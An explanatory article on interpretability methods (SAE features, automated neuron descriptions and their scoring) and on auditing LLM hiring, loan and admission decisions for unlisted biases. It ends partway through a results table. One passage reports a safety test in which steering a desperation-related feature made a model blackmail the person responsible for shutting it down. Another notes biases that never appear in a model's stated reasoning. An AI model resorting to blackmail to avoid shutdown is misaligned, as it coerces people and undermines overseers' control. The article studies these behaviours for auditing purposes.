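# Auditing systematic model biases and explaining individual features: two tasks for interpretability

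## Two kinds of question about a trained model

Interpretability is the study of what a trained machine-learning model has learned and why it gives the outputs it does. The model is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that turns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into an output, such as a label or a decision. Training sets the millions or billions of numbers in that chain automatically, and nobody writes down what any of them is for.

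Researchers ask two kinds of question about a trained model. Some ask what one small part of the network responds to. Others ask how the model's decisions shift, over many inputs, when an attribute such as an applicant's religion or the background of a photograph is present or absent. Answering many questions of the first kind doesn't always answer one of the second, even in a model simple enough to work through by hand.

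### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies and adds them using weights set in training, and passes on a new list. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number there for a given input. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the broader word "unit" for any part of a network that can have its own meaning and outputs one number per input. A neuron is the simplest kind of unit.

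Individual neurons can be hard to describe because some respond to unrelated concepts. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) inspected 128 neurons from the last convolutional layer of an image classifier and found that 31% fired for at least some unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. It can do this if each concept is a direction spread across many neurons and few concepts are present at once.

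A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to recover those directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained several on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic. They ran text through the model and recorded the list of activations, x, at a layer halfway through. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, converts x into a much longer list of numbers, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, and sets any negative ones to zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the original list as a weighted sum:

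x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_F(x)·d_F

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction the SAE has learned, and F is the size of the dictionary. Training lowers both the squared distance between x and its reconstruction x̂ and a penalty that grows with the total size of the f values. The penalty pushes most f values to zero, so a few directions must account for any one input. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature, and f₁(x) is the activation of feature 1 on input x.

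The largest dictionary held about 34 million features. On average fewer than 300 were active on a given token (a word or piece of a word), and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. The features also did not simply duplicate individual neurons. For 82% of the features that Templeton and colleagues sampled from a smaller dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer correlated with the feature above 0.3.

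The part of a model's activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct matters to the model's performance. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. So even a full set of feature descriptions would describe only an approximation of the network.

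From here on, "unit" means either a neuron or an SAE feature.

### Ablation and steering

Researchers read a unit's activations to see when it is active, and change them to learn what it does. In ablation, they set the activation to zero or try to remove it some other way, then compare the model's output before and after. In steering, they push the activation up or down. When Templeton and colleagues held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest normal value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Methods that read or change a model's internals are called white-box methods, while black-box methods use only inputs and outputs.

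Interventions are stronger evidence than correlations, but they can also mislead. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that swapping in an SAE's reconstruction alters the model even before any feature is edited. Keeping the original activations and adding only the difference that the edit makes avoids this problem. The edit may still change the answer by a route that the network never normally uses, so steering can work even though the explanation of the mechanism is wrong. Ablation can also make a working unit look idle, because deleting one of two parts that do the same job changes nothing.

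### The unit-level question

The unit-level question is what short text would let a reader, human or machine, predict a unit's activation f(x) on inputs x that were not used to write the text. Oikarinen and colleagues say the description should approximate the function f in terms people understand. A common score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

A description is therefore a hypothesis, and we improve it by looking for inputs that contradict it. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fired on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in Python code. It fired on the same misspelling in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. It didn't fire when the misspelling appeared in an English sentence, which ruled out a general typo detector. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, where nothing was misspelled. The description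 "errors in code" fits all of these results.

None of that showed how the feature affected the model's behaviour. The researchers then raised its activation while the model read correct code, and the model produced an error message for a fault that did not exist. When they made the activation strongly negative on faulty code, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug. A description of what activates a unit needs a different test from a description of what the unit does to the output.

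It is fairly easy to check that a concept is present whenever a feature fires strongly, but harder to check that the feature fires whenever the concept is present, because someone must first produce a representative sample of text about the concept. Templeton and colleagues report that they had more difficulty with the second check.

### The population-level question

Now leave the units aside and let M(x) be the model's decision on input x, with 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. Let c be an attribute, such as a stated religion. The population-level question asks for

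effect of c = average of M(x with c) − average of M(x without c)

over a large set of inputs that are otherwise the same, and then asks which attributes have an effect worth caring about. If the model approves 54% of applications with the attribute and 50% of the same applications without it, the effect is 4 percentage points.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) formally defined this quantity for image classifiers in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. They insist on "otherwise the same" because attributes often occur together. If cars and bicycles often appear in the same photographs, a method that looks for correlations may report that a classifier uses cars to recognise bicycles. The way to find out whether it does is to edit the cars out of the pictures and see whether its answers change.

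They demonstrated the point with pictures of coloured bars. The network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and in one version of the training data 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. Given enough data, the network still learned to ignore colour. Changing a bar's colour did not change the prediction, so the causal effect of colour was zero. Yet TCAV, an established method that relies on correlations inside the network, scored the importance of colour at 1.0.

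An average effect can also hide effects on individual inputs. *CEBaB* (2022), a work on measuring how concepts affect language models, separates the effect of changing a concept in one input from the effect in general. If an attribute turned 5% of applicants from rejected to approved and another 5% from approved to rejected, its average effect would be zero, even though it had changed the outcome for one applicant in ten.

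### Bias, unfairness and spurious features

When the average does move, people often call the model biased, but the word can be misleading. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses it descriptively, for a systematic shift in decisions caused by the presence or absence of an attribute. In that sense, a loan model that rejects applicants with heavy debts has a systematic bias against debt, and few people would object to it. Whether a bias is unfair is a further judgement that depends on the task.

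Much of the literature does not separate the two. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) read 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that 32% had no apparent ethical motivation, while 16% gave only a vague motivation or none. They argue that analysing bias inherently involves value judgements, and they ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. Using the term descriptively postpones these questions, which is useful as long as somebody answers them afterwards. Below, "systematic bias" has only the descriptive sense.

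A spurious feature is an attribute that predicts the right label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Here, "feature" means a property of the input, not an entry in an SAE's dictionary. The standard example, which Steinmann and colleagues (2024) use throughout *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, is a classifier that must separate waterbirds from landbirds. Most photographs of waterbirds show water, so a model can do well in training by relying on the background, but then it fails on a landbird in front of a lake. Similarly, medical models meant to diagnose pneumonia have relied on marks that identify the hospital.

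A model that relies on a spurious feature has taken a shortcut, though many papers use "shortcut" for the feature itself. As with the coloured bars, a spurious correlation in the data does not prove that the model uses it. Whether an attribute is spurious depends on the task. If the task were to classify habitats, the water would be relevant and the bird would be a distraction.

### Discovery and confirmation

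To confirm a suspected bias involving religion, an auditor can write pairs of applications, with and without a stated religion, and count the approvals. Discovering a bias tied to an attribute that nobody has named is harder, because nobody can edit an attribute into or out of an application before thinking of it. Arcuschin and colleagues use a language model to propose attributes automatically, but they acknowledge that any bias that model does not propose goes untested.

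Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the same distinction to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Some tasks start with a known concept, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. On 113 such classification tasks, classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built directly on the model's activations. In other tasks the goal is to find the concept, such as what makes people click on some headlines. They argue that SAEs are valuable for this second type because an SAE produces a list of candidate concepts without anyone specifying them. A familiar concept can still be "unknown" in this sense, since a researcher may not know in advance that surprise, for example, predicts clicks. The argument explains the negative results well. Support for the positive claim comes from two lines of work, one on generating hypotheses from text and one on tracing how language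 models produce their outputs, and neither is an audit of decisions about people.

### An invented loan model

The following example is an invented, deliberately simple model with 20 units. Each unit's activation normally varies over a range of width 1. The model adds the 20 activations to get a score and approves every application that scores 0 or more. Stating a religion on the form raises each activation by 0.05, a twentieth of its normal range, and so raises the score by 1.0.

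The 1.0 rise in score changes the decision only for applicants who were below the threshold of 0 by 1.0 or less. Applicants at or above the threshold would have been approved anyway, and those further below it are still rejected. If the affected applicants make up 4% of the total, stating a religion raises the approval rate by 4 percentage points.

Suppose a description of one unit captures everything about it except its response to religion. Suppose also that the activation is otherwise spread evenly over its range, and that half the applicants state a religion, independently of anything else the unit responds to. The shift due to religion then makes up about 0.7% of the variance in the activation, and predictions from the description correlate with the true values at roughly 0.996. Nobody who saw that score would look for an omission. The same holds for the other 19 units. All 20 descriptions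 are almost perfect, yet religion still affects the model's decisions, because the small omitted effects all push the decisions in the same direction and the model adds them up.

The size of the effect also depends on the share of applicants just below the threshold, which is not a property of the units. If that share were 10% instead of 4%, the same 20 units with the same 20 descriptions would produce an effect of 10 points.

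Measuring the 4-point effect also doesn't tell an auditor where it comes from. A different model, in which one unit rose by 1.0 and the other 19 did not react to religion, would give exactly the same result. The difference matters for repairing the model. In the second model, a good description of the responsible unit would mention religion, and removing its reaction would remove the bias. In the first model, removing one unit's reaction leaves a shift of 0.95. If the affected applicants are evenly spread, the effect then drops from 4 points to 3.8, a difference of five decisions in a test on 2,500 applications.

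Real networks need not resemble the first version. Mu and Andreas also examined a model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task on which models are known to rely on superficial cues. Some individual neurons responded to such cues, including one that made the model more likely to answer "contradiction" when the first sentence contained the word "man" and the second did not. The better a short rule described a neuron, the less accurate the model was on inputs that activated it (a correlation of −0.60). Describing individual neurons did expose the model's reliance on superficial cues, though the search for descriptions could use only the words, parts of speech and measures of word overlap that the researchers had supplied.

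How concentrated or spread out a bias is therefore depends on the particular model, and arithmetic alone cannot settle it. Three things matter in each real case. The first is the method, especially whether researchers specified in advance what to look for. The second is the test of success, since predicting a unit's activation, measuring a shift in decisions and recovering a tendency that researchers had planted are different achievements. The third is how the method fails. A description can be accurate and still omit what matters, and an audit can be sound for every attribute on its list but leave out the attribute that matters.

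## Describing single neurons and features, and testing the descriptions

Researchers can inspect a few hundred neurons by hand, but GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 307,200. In 2023 a team at OpenAI used a newer model, GPT-4, to describe them. Much of the later research on describing neurons and features extends the team's method or tries to fix its flaws.

### Explaining, simulating and scoring

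Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, put every neuron through three steps. In the explaining step, GPT-4 reads a handful of text excerpts on which the neuron was most active, with the activation shown for each token, and writes a short description. In the simulating step, GPT-4 gets the description without the activations and guesses how active the neuron will be on each token of some test excerpts. The scoring step compares the guesses with the real activations:

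score = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √( Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ (aᵢ − ā)² )

Here aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the guess, and ā and s̄ are their averages. The score is the ordinary correlation coefficient. It equals 1 if the guesses are exactly proportional to the activations, even if every guess is twice the real value, and it is around 0 if the two are unrelated. Its square is the share of the variance in activations that the guesses can account for, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to 64% and 0.15 to about 2%.

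*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), a later analysis of the same data, reports an average score of 0.15. According to OpenAI's summary, published under the paper's title, more than 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and most of the well-described ones were "not very interesting". Scores were lower in deeper layers. They were also much lower for larger models, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) note in *Automated Interpretability*, a review of this line of work.

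Descriptions written by people also scored low, though somewhat higher than GPT-4's, so GPT-4's writing was only part of the problem. A polysemantic neuron may have no good short description. Bills and colleagues therefore also tried directions that combine many neurons in a layer. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction to fit the description better, and repeated these steps. In layer 10 the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Some directions are thus much easier to describe than neurons are, but the model may not use them, since the procedure selected them for their scores. *NeuronScope* (2026) instead describes individual neurons, sorting the texts that activate each neuron into clusters and writing a separate description for each cluster.

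The choice of test excerpts also affects the score. Most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample of text contains almost no activations for the simulator to predict. The published scores come from ten excerpts per neuron, five with the highest activations and five picked at random.

Bills and colleagues had a second test, ablation scoring. While the model was running, they replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. They compared this with the change from replacing the activations with the neuron's average. A score of 1 means that the simulated activations left the predictions unchanged, and 0 means that they did no better than the average. Correlation scores tracked ablation scores reasonably well, so the researchers mostly used correlation scoring, which takes less compute. Ablation scoring intervenes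 on the model, but it still tests a description of when the neuron is active. A description could score 1 without explaining what the neuron does to the output.

### Testing the best descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked the top of this list. They counted about 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, randomly sampled 300, and tested each neuron's description on two sets of sentences. To look for false positives, they had another language model, GPT-3.5, list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron fired. (MAIA, a research agent for image models, does something similar with generated pictures.) To look for false negatives, they searched a large body of text for places where the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description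 covered them.

Neurons fired on 64% of the examples that fit GPT-4's descriptions of them (precision), and the descriptions covered 50% of the examples on which the neurons fired (recall). The average F1, which combines the two, was 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons got an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's descriptions contained real information, but they were often inaccurate. For example, a neuron described as responding to "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

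Within this group, a higher original score did not go with a better F1 (the correlation was −0.1). Some of that is to be expected, since all 300 neurons had scores between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little room for a relationship to appear. But how could descriptions with such high scores have so many errors? Huang and colleagues explain it with a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the description "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is false. The original test exposes the error only if one of the five random excerpts happens to contain "2001". If a share p of all excerpts contains it, the chance of that is

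1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

With one excerpt in a thousand, the test misses the error about 99.5% of the time and can give the description a perfect score. A test that draws half its examples from each year gives a precision of 0.5. OpenAI had claimed only that a description scoring 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior", which is compatible with these results.

Other measures have the same weakness. When Oikarinen and colleagues made massive changes to the labels that mark where a concept is present, many commonly used scores for unit descriptions did not change.

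Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons had the causal role that their descriptions suggest. Suppose a neuron represents years and the model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers run the prompt again but give the neuron the activation it had for "The year after 2000 is". If the model gets the year from this neuron, its answer should change to 2001. They built such tasks for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which cover about 80,000 of the descriptions, and swapped the activations of whole groups of neurons at once.

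Swapping neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions changed the answers about as often as swapping neurons chosen at random. The one exception was neurons described as responding to numbers. Swapping neurons whose activations closely followed the relevant words changed the answers much more often, so the failure of the descriptions was not due to a lack of causally important neurons. In the first layer, swapping the top 20% of neurons by that measure had 80% of the effect of swapping the entire layer. That is still hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer. In this respect, GPT-2 XL was closer to the version of the loan model in which 20 units each shift a little than to the version in which one unit produces the whole effect.

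Some descriptions were also too vague to test. More than 30% of those in the OpenAI dataset contain the phrase "related to". For example, "mentions of pizza and related food items" doesn't specify whether pasta or flour counts. Another description, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for descriptions, though most people would find it harder to read.

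### Detection scores for SAE features

SAEs were meant to solve the problem of polysemantic neurons, but they produce so many features that describing them with the original method became too expensive. EleutherAI, a research organisation, estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. A language model reads 40 short texts on which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. A judge, also a language model, then gets the description and five new texts at a time. It answers 1 for each text on which it expects the feature to be active and 0 for the others. The researchers call this detection, and the score is the share of correct answers. Their standard test uses 100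 texts that activate the feature and 100 that don't, so guessing scores about 50%.

In detection, the judge predicts only whether the feature fires on a text, not how strongly. Paulo and colleagues argue that little is lost, because a typical feature is inactive on more than 99.9% of text, and knowing whether it is active accounts for most of its variation. In a companion test called fuzzing, words in each text are marked, and the judge decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature.

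What the judge sees still matters a great deal. Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 texts. The 100 strongest activations, between 8 and 10, are all on texts about churches, mosques and temples. The other 900, between 1 and 3, are on texts that mention a person's religion. A describer that sees only the 20 strongest examples writes "religious buildings".

If a tester uses 50 of the strongest texts and 50 inactive ones, the judge can get all 100 right. Another tester checks the same description of the same feature with ten texts from each tenth of the ranking, from strongest to weakest, and 100 inactive texts. The judge gets all the inactive texts right but recognises only the ten active texts about buildings, so the score is (10 + 100) / 200, or 55%, barely better than guessing. For an auditor of loan decisions, the weak activations are the important ones, because application forms mention religions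 and not cathedrals. An auditor who searched the descriptions for "applicant's religion" would miss this feature. Mislabelled features have also caused problems in clinical text.

Paulo and colleagues report a real case of the same mistake. One feature of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, fired most strongly on the word "buffer", but also fired on "buffet", "buffs" and the name "Buffy". The describer used the strongest examples and wrote about things that separate or protect. This description scored 0.74 on detection. A description based on examples from the whole range of activation strengths included the other words and scored 0.93. If the judge made no mistakes on the inactive texts, these scores mean it recognised 48 of the 100 active texts with the narrow description and 86 with the broad one.

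Sampling from the whole range can also make a description worse. Another feature fired most strongly on text about meals and leftovers. The description based on its strongest examples scored 0.89. The one based on examples from the whole range was a vague sentence about prepositions, articles and words for quantity, and it scored 0.54. Broader samples did better on average, but neither method was better for every feature.

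Detection and fuzzing can give the same description very different scores. One feature's description, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The judge could tell whether marked words were the right kind of verb, but such verbs occur in nearly every text, so the description did not help it pick out the texts that activate the feature.

Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the inactive texts are another weak point. If a feature fires on "bank" only when the word means a riverbank, a random inactive text will rarely contain "bank" at all, so the judge will correctly reject it even with the description "the word bank". As with the year 2001, testing the description requires searching for cases that would contradict it. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking such cases from texts that activate similar features.

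### Descriptions of an untrained network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the method to trained and random transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They took the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and made several random versions of each. In one, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. In another, they kept only the trained token embeddings (the list of numbers that stands for each token at the input) and randomized the other weights. A third was the network before training. They then trained SAEs on the trained and random versions and had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE.

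In many settings, the fuzzing scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models than in the larger ones. As a control, the researchers replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so that the same token looked different each time it appeared. Scores then fell nearly to chance.

The control suggests that a feature can score well by responding to a single word. A random network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time, and an SAE can pick those numbers out. Many features of the random networks fired on only one word, such as "papers", "small" or "tasks". A judge that reads the description "the word papers" can easily predict when such a feature is active, and the description is correct. Trained networks had features like this too, but in their later layers the activations spread over more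 words. Only trained networks had features that both responded to many different words and had high-scoring descriptions.

A high average score does not show that an SAE has found anything the model learned. The score measures how well a description predicts a feature's activations, and it can be high even for features that don't come from training. Heap and colleagues report that the features of trained models were more complex, and they don't conclude that SAEs on those models find nothing the models learned. They recommend comparing each result with one from a random network, as a drug trial compares patients with a placebo group. In an audit, a high average score would be poor evidence that an SAE's features cover the considerations behind the model's decisions.

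### Description scores and steering

A good description of when a learned feature is active can also miss what the feature does to the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation when they raised its activation. The texts that activated it had no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. They also devised a score for effects, which measures how much more plausible a judge finds a description after reading text generated with the feature changed. Features with low fuzzing scores scored slightly higher on this measure than features with high ones. Some features that look uninterpretable are probably easier to describe by their effects.

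In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared description scores with steering performance at the level of whole SAEs. They trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five designs and six sparsity levels. The description score was the average accuracy of a judge predicting which texts activate a feature. To measure steering, they raised a feature's activation while the model followed an instruction. Another judge gave the output separate ratings from 0 to 2 for presence of the intended concept, instruction-following and fluency. They combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, so a zero on any of the three gives zero overall.

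To see whether SAEs with better descriptions also steer better, they compared all 4,005 possible pairs and computed Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in which the two rankings agree − pairs in which they disagree) / all pairs

The correlation between description scores and steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the better description score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The relationship is real, but weak as a basis for choosing an SAE. It was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features per token (0.54), and slightly negative among those with about 520 (−0.22), although each of these groups had only 15 SAEs.

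Wang and colleagues then selected features that steer well by raising one feature at a time, measuring how much the probabilities of the most likely next tokens changed, and keeping the features that caused large changes. The average steering score rose from 0.133 to 0.328 in the smallest of the three models and roughly doubled in the other two. The correlation between an SAE's description score and the percentage by which selection improved its steering was −0.069, with an interval from −0.202 to 0.067, so it could well be zero.

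They conclude that the relationship between description and steering disappears among the features that steer best. The measurement doesn't quite establish that, because it uses each SAE's improvement in steering score, not its final score. If selection had doubled every SAE's score, the improvement would be unrelated to the descriptions, but the final scores would still have the same tau of 0.298. The study also compares average scores of SAEs, so it can't tell us whether a particular feature with a good description will steer well. It does show that a good description score can't replace testing the effect.

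### Predicting effects from weights and connections

If the texts that activate a feature are a poor guide to its effects, the network's weights may be a better one. An SAE feature has a direction it reads from, which determines when it is active, and a direction it writes to, which it adds to the model's activations. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the second to work out which tokens a feature makes more likely, without running the model on any text:

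token scores = N(d) · U

Here d is the direction the feature writes to, N is the rescaling the model applies before its output, and U is the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score for each token in its vocabulary. For one feature of Gemma 2 9B, the top tokens included "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". A similar calculation with the direction the feature reads from gives the input tokens that tend to activate it.

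Liu and Deng counted a feature as having a clear meaning if its top tokens were similar in spelling and in the model's own representation, and if a few tokens stood out from the rest. By this standard, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models had a clear effect on the output. That share depends on where they set the cut-offs, but the variation between layers was more stable. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from near zero in the early layers to more than half in the last. Its early features mostly recognised input tokens instead.

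They tested the predictions by ablation. In each of several layers they took 100 features with clear meanings, found the text on which each was most active, and set the feature to zero. They measured how much this changed the score of the feature's top token, and compared that change with the effect of removing another feature of similar size that was active at the same place but had no clear set of tokens. Removing the feature with the clear meaning had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features.

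This is good evidence that weights can predict a direct effect on a particular word, at least on the text where the feature is strongest. But most features in the Gemma models had no such clear effect. Some may change which earlier words the next layer attends to, or affect the output through several further features. A list of tokens can't describe either kind of effect.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) contains preliminary work on these longer routes. The researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that looked nearly identical. Both were active on the same token of the question, had similar top examples, and directly favoured green-related tokens. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

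The two features differed in which later features they fed into. To find those later features, the researchers computed the connections between features from the weights and gave priority to pairs that are often active together, which moved connections with little practical effect down the list. The feature that controlled the answer fed into features for naming colours, while the other fed into features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green, the model gave it, but with the second feature suppressed it gave the code for blue.

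They then tried the method on ten groups of three to five features, deliberately chosen to look alike so that the test would be hard. In each group, suppressing only one of the features changed the answer to a given prompt, and the language model Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features by how likely they were to be that one. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when it saw only the top examples, 0.446 when it also saw the tokens that each feature directly favours, and 0.355 when it saw the later features as well. In a group of five, going from 0.457 to 0.355 moves the right feature from an average position of about 2.8 to about 2.4, so the ranking was far from reliable even with the extra information.

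The same problem arose in a safety audit. In a test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Several features related to desperation looked relevant, but raising one made the model resort to blackmail, while raising the others had no effect. Only the feature that led to blackmail had later connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of talking about it. These connections helped the researchers decide which feature to watch, but they needed the steering experiment to confirm its effect on the model's behaviour.

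### When no description mentions a bias

Mu and Andreas warned in 2020 that failing to find an explanation for a bias in a model's neurons doesn't mean the model is free of that bias. The warning still holds when language models generate the explanations, even though they aren't restricted to a fixed list of concepts the way Mu and Andreas's search was.

Some units get no usable description. In the OpenAI study this was true of most neurons, any of which could have contributed to a biased decision. With SAEs, the problem comes partly from the text researchers use to collect activations. Paulo and colleagues ran ten million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B with an SAE of about 131,000 features per layer. On average, 30% of the features were active no more than 200 times, and 15% were never active. On text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% were never active. A feature that responds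 to something common on loan forms but rare on the web could therefore get no description, or one based on a few odd examples.

Existing descriptions also leave things out. Half of the activity of OpenAI's best-described neurons fell outside their descriptions. In the 20-unit loan model, a description could omit religion and still predict its unit almost perfectly. An auditor who finds no mention of religion in a list of descriptions therefore still has to compare applications that state a religion with the same applications without it.

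## Auditing hiring, loan and admission decisions for biases nobody listed in advance

Social scientists have long tested employers by sending them applications that differ in a single attribute, such as the applicant's name. Researchers now test language models the same way. For *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) had a language model write 70 yes-or-no questions about decisions such as granting a mortgage or a work visa, with blanks for a person's age, gender and race. Nine ages, three genders and five races gave 135 versions of each question, or 9,450 in all. Anthropic's Claude 2 was more likely to answer yes for women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and less likely for people over 60.

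An audit like this can find biases only in the attributes on its list. Tamkin and colleagues named religion, income and health among the attributes they had not tested. Later audits also used fixed lists. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested race and gender in hiring and found differences of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) also starts from protected attributes and defers the search for neutral-looking details that reveal those attributes.

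Arcuschin and colleagues automated the choice of attributes and looked for "unverbalized" biases, which shift a model's decisions but rarely appear among its stated reasons. Many models write out their reasoning before they decide, and a person or another model can monitor that text. But when Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, they found no mention of either in the reasoning.

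### Choosing attributes and writing pairs

They audited three tasks, using 1,336 résumés for a software job, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The résumés came from Karvonen and Marks. For each task, they sorted the applications into ten clusters by similarity of meaning and took three from each. OpenAI's o3 model read these 30 and proposed attributes that might influence a decision, without seeing any of the tested models' answers.

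o3's prompt included instructions to imagine a "malicious or biased human" and to look out for protected attributes. Nobody listed the attributes in advance, but the instructions pointed o3 towards kinds of bias that people already worry about.

Each proposal included one instruction to make the attribute more prominent and another to remove or reverse it. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, followed both to produce two versions of each application. For example, it turned a résumé in the name of Geoffrey Sullivan into one for Keisha Sullivan and one for Emily Sullivan, to test for a response to names associated with Black Americans. Both versions were edited, so any general effect of editing should cancel out.

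A third model, GPT-5.2, then checked up to 100 pairs per attribute for any other changes that could affect the decision. If fewer than 75% of the pairs were acceptable, the researchers dropped the attribute. This left 90 attributes for hiring, 152 for loans and 79 for admissions.

The next filter removed attributes that the tested model openly used. The model first decided on unedited applications, and another language model checked which attributes its reasoning cited. The researchers removed any attribute cited in more than 30% of answers. They later applied the same limit to the edited pairs, but only to pairs whose two versions got different decisions.

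### Counting flipped decisions

McNemar's test also uses only the pairs with different decisions. If an attribute has no effect, these flips should go each way about equally often, like tosses of a fair coin. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model approves only the version with the attribute, c the number in which it approves only the other version, and n the total number of pairs. Then

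effect = (b − c) / n

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The value z is the imbalance measured in standard deviations. If the attribute has no effect, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time.

On the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often over 2,500 pairs. The following counts are illustrative, chosen to match that result. Suppose the model approved only the minority-religion version in 224 pairs and only the majority-religion version in 131. The difference is 93, which is 3.7% of 2,500, and

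z = 93 / √355 ≈ 4.9

Chance alone would produce an imbalance this large less than once in a million tests. The other 2,145 pairs, in which both versions got the same decision, do not affect z.

Testing many attributes requires a stricter threshold. If an auditor tests 100 attributes that have no effect and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, about five will look like biases. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the accepted risk for each attribute falls to 0.05%, and z must be above 3.48 or below -3.48. With 355 flips, the difference needed rises from 37 to 66, or from 1.5 to 2.6 percentage points. The religion effect is well above this threshold, but an effect of 2 percentage points would be below it.

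To save money, Arcuschin and colleagues tested in stages, starting with about 200 pairs and doubling the sample size at each stage. Checking the results repeatedly creates more opportunities for a false alarm, so they set a higher threshold in the early stages. If t is the share of the available pairs used so far, the threshold with 100 attributes is 3.48/√t, which is about 7.0 after a quarter of the pairs and 4.9 after half. They stopped testing an attribute once it passed the threshold or its simulated chance of ever passing fell below 1%. The study cost about $5,000, roughly a third less than it would have without early stopping.

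### Results for seven models

The researchers tested seven models from 2025: two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They reported 52 unverbalized biases, averaging 3.4 percentage points. The table shows how many models had each kind of bias and the range of effects in percentage points.

| The model favours | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
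|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 models, 2.8–5.1 | 5 models, 1.5–2.8 | 3 models, 2.6–6.0 |
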